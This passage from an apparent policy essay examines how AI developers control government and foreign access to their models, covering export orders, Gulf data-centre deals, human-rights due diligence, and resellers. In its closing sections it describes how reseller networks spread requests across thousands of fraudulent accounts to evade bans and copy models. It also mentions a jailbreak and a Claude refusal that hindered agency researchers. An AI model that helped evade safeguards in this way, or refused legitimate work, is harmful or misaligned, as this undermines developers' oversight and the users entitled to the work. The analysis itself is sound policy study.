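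Neither case shows that the delay prevented any misuse. A delay is most useful if the developer sells access to the model in the meantime, watches how people abuse it and is willing to cancel the release. Delay also has a drawback. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", and people waited roughly that long for Muse Spark Open.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The evidence for this is better than for refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that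 a user supplied in the prompt, and a state weapons programme has plenty of it. The method also suits hacking less well than biology, because a model that writes good software has already learned most of what it needs to write malware, and a developer can't filter out programming without ruining the product.

### Hosting abroad and the Gulf deals

Foreign governments want open models largely for fast local service and to keep data in the country. A company can provide both without releasing the weights if it runs the model in a data centre there.

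| Arrangement | Who runs the hardware | Who holds the weights | Can the supplier stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The supplier or its cloud partner | The supplier | Yes |
| Data centre in the customer's country under the supplier's control | The supplier, perhaps in a local firm's building | The supplier | Yes, unless the host seizes the machines |
| Model on a government's closed network | The government | The government has a copy | Only if the contract or technical locks allow it |
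| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone | No |

OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, follows the second model in its largest project. The programme helps governments build data centres and offers them local versions of ChatGPT. Its first partnership was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus under an agreement between the U.S. and the UAE, and the Emirati technology group G42 leads a consortium that includes American partners.

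Under the plan announced that month, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the agreement between the governments included guarantees against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 his department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, subject to security and reporting requirements.

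If OpenAI operates the cluster as planned, it can keep control of the weights and stop answering requests. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June is good evidence that a supplier can shut off a model on computers it controls. Nobody has yet tried this against a government that hosts the machines. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell what notice OpenAI would have to give or whether the UAE has any right to continued service.

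The cluster is still at an early stage. Its first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus, are due this year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that this phase is almost finished. It quotes an executive at a state AI company who says that work "never stopped" during the war in the Gulf, though he has an interest in saying so. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) found this phase's progress unclear and the later phases still only planned. Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and planners are now splitting the five-gigawatt project into smaller sites.

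In early November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes how the state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to plan production and sales, while its own experts keep control of key decisions. Most of this is ordinary business, but public administration needs more care because Anthropic has linked UAE officials to a covert influence campaign. OpenAI can at least watch for misuse and cut off the service if it finds any.

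EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has also suggested exporting AI services from the campus. The users might then include ministries in third countries. If G42 sold the access and kept the customer records, OpenAI would have to rely on an Emirati company to tell it which governments were using its models.

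## The case for leaving the decision to the home government

Nvidia needed the American government's permission to ship advanced chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi. Some people think AI companies should treat sales of their models the same way. They think a company should obey its government's rules, apply for licences where it needs them and report misuse, but not set its own foreign policy.

Governments know things that companies can't find out. Anthropic could not tell whether the hackers in Changsha were state employees, contractors or ambitious students. An intelligence agency that intercepts messages and pays informants has a better chance of finding out, and it can warn a company about a customer whose paperwork is in order.

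The U.S. government can also apply the same rule to every American competitor at once. Anthropic turns away the Singapore subsidiaries of Baidu and Tencent, but OpenAI and Google have sold to them, so Anthropic loses the revenue and the subsidiaries still get strong American models. If the law banned such sales, no American company would lose customers to another by refusing them.

Americans have good reason to trust Congress over Anthropic, because elected officials answer to voters and courts, while a chief executive answers to a board. That reason is weaker for a Canadian programmer, who can't vote in American elections, and it barely applies to customers of Moonshot or Alibaba, because China's government doesn't face competitive elections.

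Anthropic accepts part of this case, even though it makes many rules of its own. On 10 June 2026 it called for more American oversight of AI, including a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to TimesLIVE. Two days later, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

### Why using a model had not counted as an export

Under American export law, the government lists sensitive goods, software and technology and decides which destinations, buyers or uses require a licence. The exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. An export doesn't have to cross a border: an engineer in Texas who shows controlled designs to a foreign colleague is also exporting under the law.

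The bureau can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China. A letter is quicker than a general rule, but it binds only the company that receives it.

Using a model through an API does not fit this scheme well, because the weights stay on the provider's computers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the Commerce Department had consistently said that remote use of software was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on advisory opinions to that effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

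Weights are more like ordinary exports, because someone can copy them to a foreign computer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the first to put model weights under export control. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed a quadrillion operations a second. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the United States had no working export rule written for AI models.

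### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Officials could take up to 30 days to look for dangerous hacking abilities and other risks to national security. The scheme was voluntary, and according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the order expressly created no duty to obtain a licence or clearance.

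Anthropic gave officials an early look at its new models, then released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners on 9 June.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the second Mondaq analysis, the deadline was 90 minutes.

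Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let through a French citizen in Chicago, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

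Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on that basis, and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, the government had at least asked first.

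On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had retrained the classifier that missed the jailbreak. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it's hard to say how much the order achieved.

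OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without a shutdown like Anthropic's. The administration had reportedly asked it to stagger the release. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, says the developer showed its models to officials and then released them to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks.

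The request did less damage than the order because nobody lost a service they already used. But a customer can't ask a court to strike down a request, and by 26 June OpenAI had seen what the government could do instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

### Two legal grounds and one lawsuit

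The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

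Mayer Brown finds problems with both. The law defines technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. The plans for a missile engine clearly qualify, but the letter did not specify which item anyone needed Fable 5 to make or use. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The firm accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had a factual basis.

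The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, also casts doubt on the government's position. It would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that the bureau does not already have that power. This isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set aside the government's order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

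Legion dropped its claims in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The withdrawal left untested the government's claim that API access can be an export. Anthropic was best placed to test that claim, but it was not a party to the case and chose to negotiate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

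### What the law covers in December 2026

The United States still has no general export rule on AI models. In November it formally removed the only classification it had created for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same measure, in force since 19 November, also controls remote access to advanced chips.

The November rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Much like Anthropic's own ownership rule, it also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. G42 would therefore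 need to be careful about renting chips in Abu Dhabi to Chinese firms. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule about chips and servers, not about a model's answers.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). In early December, congressional leaders approved three other measures, on chips and chipmaking equipment, for the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

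If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would probably change little for ordinary Claude users until the bureau decided to control a particular model. The bureau could then repeat the June order with stronger legal authority. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead publish technical thresholds for worrying models, so every developer knows the limits in advance.

China is moving in a similar direction. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A later draft would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times) describes limits on core technology for models that are trained on "important data"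 and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten. Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence.

China's commerce ministry gives much the same reason as Washington did, that malicious users could attack critical infrastructure. But the draft rules would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and they would create a quicker procedure for exports involving open-source AI. If the final rules keep these terms, a Chinese developer may find it easier to publish a model's weights, which it can never recall, than to run the model privately for a foreign customer.

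The European Union approaches the problem through human rights. Under its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, an exporter needs permission to sell unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for repression. The provision covers products designed specially for covert surveillance, so it could apply to a platform like the one in Mali if a European firm exported it, but probably not to a general-purpose model from Mistral.

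### Did the order make anyone safer?

The best defence of the June order is that it did little harm compared with the danger. Customers lost access to two models for less than three weeks. If a jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, a spy agency might have collected working exploits within hours, and no later fix could have taken them back. Experts cited by TimesLIVE think models of this class could greatly speed up sophisticated attacks, especially on banks with old, interconnected systems.

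That defence depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence suggests it was minor. Weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the new classifier, though this is Anthropic's account of an assessment of its own work.

The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't publish. It could still have given Anthropic the details in confidence, since the company had to fix the problem, but Anthropic says it received no specifics. The government was also fighting Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, which gave critics a reason to doubt the government's motives. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order, but the government will find it hard to dispel the suspicion without explaining its decision.

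Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), objects that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview succeeded more often, so Cody somewhat overstates how similar the companies' models were, but he is right that the order gave OpenAI an advantage. One of the main reasons to leave these decisions to the government is that it can bind all competitors at once, and it gave up that ability by targeting one company. Anthropic has since asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

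Cody also compares the order with American attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could publish the mathematics. Controls on chipmaking machines work better, he argues, because those machines are heavy and few companies make them, whereas a model is a file that someone can send in seconds. This is a strong argument about weights that a developer has published or a thief has stolen, but it doesn't apply to Fable 5, which ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic turned the model off the same day, for spies but also for American programmers and allied ministries.

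A narrower order would have been hard to write. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinate export controls, introduced limits on software for breaking into computers. According to Cody, the wording also covered legitimate penetration testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its own proposed version after researchers and companies objected. A rule about models that can hack would face the same difficulty.

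A narrower order would also require companies to know more about their users. Dean Ball, who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, warned that people should expect to prove their citizenship before using Anthropic's models. Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on nationality.

### States that depend on someone else's models

The shutdown affected allied governments that had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski classify the United States and China as producer states and all other countries as dependent states, to varying degrees. They argue that a country is easier to attack if it loses access to frontier models while its enemies keep theirs. Ordinary continuity plans didn't help in June because they cover a supplier's breakdown, not an order from the supplier's government to stop supplying.

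The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied states that control the hubs of global networks. Such a state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. The June order is an example of the chokepoint effect. Anthropic's promise to tell the American government about patterns of misuse may create a mild version of the panopticon effect.

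Few dependent states can build their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a state that could match today's leaders for $1 billion would need $8 billion to $43 billion to match the leaders three years later. The United States and China also control about 90% of the relevant computing power.

One objection is that the danger lies mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. A ministry with those problems would gain more from fixing them than from guaranteed access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

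A state that loses access can switch to an open-weight model. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The gap is large, but it overstates what most foreign customers would lose, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The test also measured skill at attack, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model would help a defender.

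For a conscientious company, the most important objection is that revocable access is also its best protection against misuse. The power to switch off a model worries the French government, but it also lets OpenAI cut off a ministry that uses ChatGPT to hunt dissidents. A company shouldn't give up that power, but it can promise customers to use it only in response to misuse or when the law requires it. Governments can limit how often the law requires it.

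The Blaze's opinion column *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) suggests that the United States give easier access to NATO members and partners such as Japan and South Korea if they meet strong security standards. The government would license transfers of weights more strictly than ordinary use of a monitored API, because a recipient with a copy of the weights keeps the model's abilities. These distinctions make more sense than one rule for all foreigners. But an allied government can misuse a model too, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that dependent states will ever fully believe a promise of continued access.

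### When the government has not decided

A company can leave a decision to its government only if the government has made one, and the American government hasn't made one about most foreign customers. The builder of Mali's surveillance platform would have lost access to Fable 5 in June, but only because everyone lost access. A government may also tolerate misuse by a friendly government. The United States wants to sell AI infrastructure to the United Arab Emirates, so it has a reason to play down the covert influence campaign that Anthropic linked to Emirati officials.

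The law therefore works better as a minimum than as a complete policy. A company can follow every licensing rule and still ban a customer whose conduct the government has ignored. It is harder to justify serving a customer the government has barred, so a company that thinks an order is mistaken should challenge it in court or argue for a change.

A company can also prepare for the next order. It could record the nationality of users who want its most dangerous models, and build a way to cut off one country or group of users without affecting the rest. It could also tell customers which older model will replace the newest one if it becomes unavailable. These measures might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for verified Americans in June, though its Canadian customers would still have lost it.

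## The case for one human-rights test for every government

A company that lets its home government decide which governments can use its models will tend to treat that government's allies more leniently than its rivals, even when they do the same things. Supporters of a human-rights test argue that spying on dissidents is wrong whoever orders it. They want companies to ask the same questions about every government that wants a model, including their own and its allies.

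"Foreign" is a poor guide to right and wrong because it depends on where the company is based. If OpenAI refused only Chinese police and Moonshot refused only American police, each could still help its own country's police track protesters. Anthropic's ownership rule blocks a Chinese-owned hotel chain but does not by itself block an allied country's secret police. On this view, a company that refuses only its home state's rivals is following a foreign policy that does not protect people from abuse by the governments it still serves.

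A company can apply the same test to every government and still approve some uses and refuse others. International human rights law allows surveillance that has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate, such as a court-approved phone tap on a suspected kidnapper. A police force that gets warrants might therefore pass, while Mali's surveillance platform, for which the warrant requirement was dropped, would fail whichever government ran it.

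A human-rights test goes further than banning users after they misuse a model, because the company examines a government customer before the sale and can refuse a use that the customer's own law allows.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Companies can use a test that already exists, the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles say companies should respect human rights everywhere, even where national law demands less. They are not a treaty and create no new legal duties. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, developed them for the UN from 2005 to 2011, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them.

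To apply the human-rights test, a company identifies whom its business might harm and how badly, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its measures work and reports on them. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it helps repair the damage. It should deal first with the most severe harms, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they are reversible. It should also consult the people at risk, or independent experts if talking to those people would endanger them.

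What the company owes depends on its part in the harm. Ruggie (2016) distinguishes three kinds of involvement, each with its own responsibility:

- A company causes harm if its own actions do the damage, for example if it leaks the names of people who complained about the police. It must stop and repair the damage.
- It contributes if it helps someone else do the damage, for example if its engineers adapt a model to pick out critics. It must end its own part, press the customer to stop the rest and help with repair.
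- It is linked to harm if a customer uses its product to hurt people without any contribution from the company. It should press the customer to stop and consider ending the relationship, but the Principles don't require it to pay for repairs.

A company still has a duty when it is only linked to a harm. Principle 13, as quoted by the Carter Center, covers harms connected to a company's products through its business relationships "even if they have not contributed to those impacts". And if the company learns that a ministry is using its model to hunt critics but keeps the service running, it seems to have gone from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

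### An order from an interior ministry

Suppose an interior ministry wants a model to summarise the 50,000 complaints it receives each month about potholes, permits and police conduct, and to list the main problems in each district every week. This is a good use of AI. But the ministry also runs the police, and an official would only have to change the prompt to make the same model rank people by how often or how angrily they criticise the government.

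| Step | What the company does | What goes into the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Identify likely harm | Checks how the ministry has treated critics and asks local lawyers and rights groups what could go wrong | The ministry must disclose which offices will use the model and which databases it will connect |
| Act | Removes names before complaints reach the model and blocks answers about individuals | The model may sort complaints by subject and district but may not score, rank or profile people |
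| Track | Searches the logs for requests about named people | An independent auditor may inspect logs and connected systems without notice |
| Report | Publishes the purpose of the contract and a summary of each audit | The ministry may not keep the contract's existence or the audit results secret |
| Help repair damage | Preserves evidence and helps people challenge decisions based on a ranking | The ministry must delete rankings, reverse decisions based on them and offer a way to complain |

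A complaint from "the only doctor in the village" identifies its author even without a name, so the company has to block answers about individuals as well as remove names. It should also run the model on computers it controls, so that it can see the requests and logs.

The auditor can't rely on small samples. If 1% of requests were to rank critics, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one request in 10,000 was, a sample that size would miss them all about 97% of the time. A single request may be enough to produce a list of a thousand names, so software has to search every request, and the auditor has to check what it flags and test whether it misses anything.

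The contract should also require immediate suspension of the service if the ministry ranks people, connects the model to a police watch list, alters logs or turns away the auditor. A mistake that harms nobody, such as a clerk pasting in an unredacted letter, might lead to a warning and 30 days to fix the process. Under the Principles, companies should also consider whether ending a relationship would itself hurt people, so the ministry should be able to export the ordinary complaints and keep repairing roads.

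The ministry could still feed the original complaints to another model. If the ministry has a record of jailing critics, the company should probably refuse the order, since compensation is a poor remedy for years in prison.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has already cut off part of an allied country's military. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibited such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

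On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He also said Microsoft has refused to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world" for more than two decades. Microsoft continued its cyber security work for Israel.

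The Israeli military did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so its account is largely missing. Sources cited in the extract said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment.

Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military purposes.

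Microsoft finished its review in 2026, and the final findings matched those of the previous September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the company promised stricter checks before deals with security agencies, policy reviews when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns. The checks apply to security bodies worldwide, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026). The head of Microsoft Israel had left in May, after an internal investigation that reportedly examined whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the military's use of its systems.

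Microsoft acted against a close American ally, which is good evidence that a company can apply its rules to allied governments. But it learned of the problem from journalists. Neither the company nor its lawyers looked at the stored data, because Microsoft had promised customers not to, so the review relied on Microsoft's own business records. Smith admits that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A contract like the one for the interior ministry would have given an auditor the right to inspect the data, although an intelligence agency might well have refused to sign it.

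### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The other case concerns a company's home government, so it isn't foreign misuse. It is relevant here because a standard for every government has to cover the company's own.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

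In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objects to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. He considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and thinks the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough, and he accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical for defence.

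The department says that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

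The government issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and she permanently blocked one designation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The rulings can both stand because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and, the judges there held, requires no hostile intent. They thought the department could reasonably worry that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion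 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the second law more narrowly. In her view, a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not give the government grounds to blacklist it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

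On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

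If the ruling stands, holding every government to one standard becomes expensive for American companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the US government may now be able to use FASCSA designations against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that writes human-rights limits into a contract with a foreign ministry risks losing that customer. If it asks the Pentagon for the same limits, it may also lose every defence contractor that uses its model on Pentagon work.

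Anthropic's restrictions were narrower than a single test for all governments would require. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. A Canadian has the same human right to privacy as an American, so a consistent test would also have to limit mass surveillance abroad.

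### Can a company keep to one standard?

Secrecy is probably the biggest practical problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its restrictions by technical means. The Pentagon's version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. An inspector with a security clearance could read such scores and report breaches without revealing operations. If a government won't accept any outside check, an AI company can still refuse to supply a model for the most dangerous uses, but it will have to trust the government not to use the model for them.

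Others object that companies lack democratic authority. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. Supporters reply that refusing to sell is different from giving orders. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Most governments, including the American one, have also ratified the main treaty on which a privacy test would rest.

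That reply is convincing when a company refuses before a sale, because the customer can still choose another supplier. It is weaker if only two or three companies make models that are good enough, and weaker still if a company withdraws service during a military operation. Companies should therefore make the limits clear from the start, and a contract with an army needs a handover period, which a contract with an interior ministry might not need.

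Critics also point out that allies and rivals pose different risks, and a good test accounts for this. A company can reasonably demand fewer audits where independent courts and a free press are likely to expose abuse, as long as it doesn't assume that every ally has them. The test is also less useful against espionage. If a rival's spies steal the plans for a drone, they may do great strategic damage without clearly violating anyone's human rights. A company that cares about such harm needs another rule, which may have to favor some countries over others.

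Finally, a refused customer may go elsewhere. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to use Amazon, and the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June 2026, according to its technology chief, quoted by MeriTalk. Under the Guiding Principles, the customer's other options don't excuse a company for taking part. But the refusals may not have protected any Palestinians or Americans from surveillance. A refusal would have to delay the customer, leave it with a worse tool or persuade other suppliers to ask for the same limits.

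## Whether resellers and copying defeat refusals

A government that one company refuses can look for another supplier. It can also reach the same model through a reseller, or use a local model whose developer trained it on that model's answers. Neither of these two routes requires breaking into anyone's computers. If both worked perfectly, a refusal would only delay the government briefly and make it spend some money.

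### How resellers hide their customers

Much of the demand for resellers is innocent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes the market partly to regional bans and partly to prices aimed at large companies. Researchers in China submit many papers to the main AI conferences but can't buy Claude or ChatGPT from the developers, and many students couldn't afford the official prices. Resellers offer them access at a discount.

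A reseller can also hide misuse among ordinary customers' requests. It opens thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sends its customers' requests through them. It can spread one customer's requests across hundreds of accounts and mix many customers' requests in a single account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed bulk copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. These networks also use cloud platforms that offer the same model, so the developer may see only part of the traffic.

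Spreading requests across many accounts can make each account look unremarkable. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

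Even so, a reseller's customer still faces the original model's refusals and classifiers. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals had evaded its regional ban by connecting through rented servers in the United States. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of its weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. Filters protect much less against a police force that wants ordinary software for tracking people, so a reseller may serve it almost as well as its own account would.

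The customer also has to trust the reseller, which can read every request. Some resellers save the conversations and sell them to AI laboratories. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own reseller through a shell company. That reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which suggests it was set up to collect the answers. Some resellers also mislead customers about which model they are getting. An intelligence service would have good reason to avoid such resellers or run its own.

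### What a copied model gains and loses

Companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on the answers of a larger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind.

The most valuable material for copying a model is its reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on material from three commercial models. The table shows how many problems the small model then solved on a school mathematics test and a harder competition mathematics test.

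| What the small model learned from | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.57% | 16.33% |
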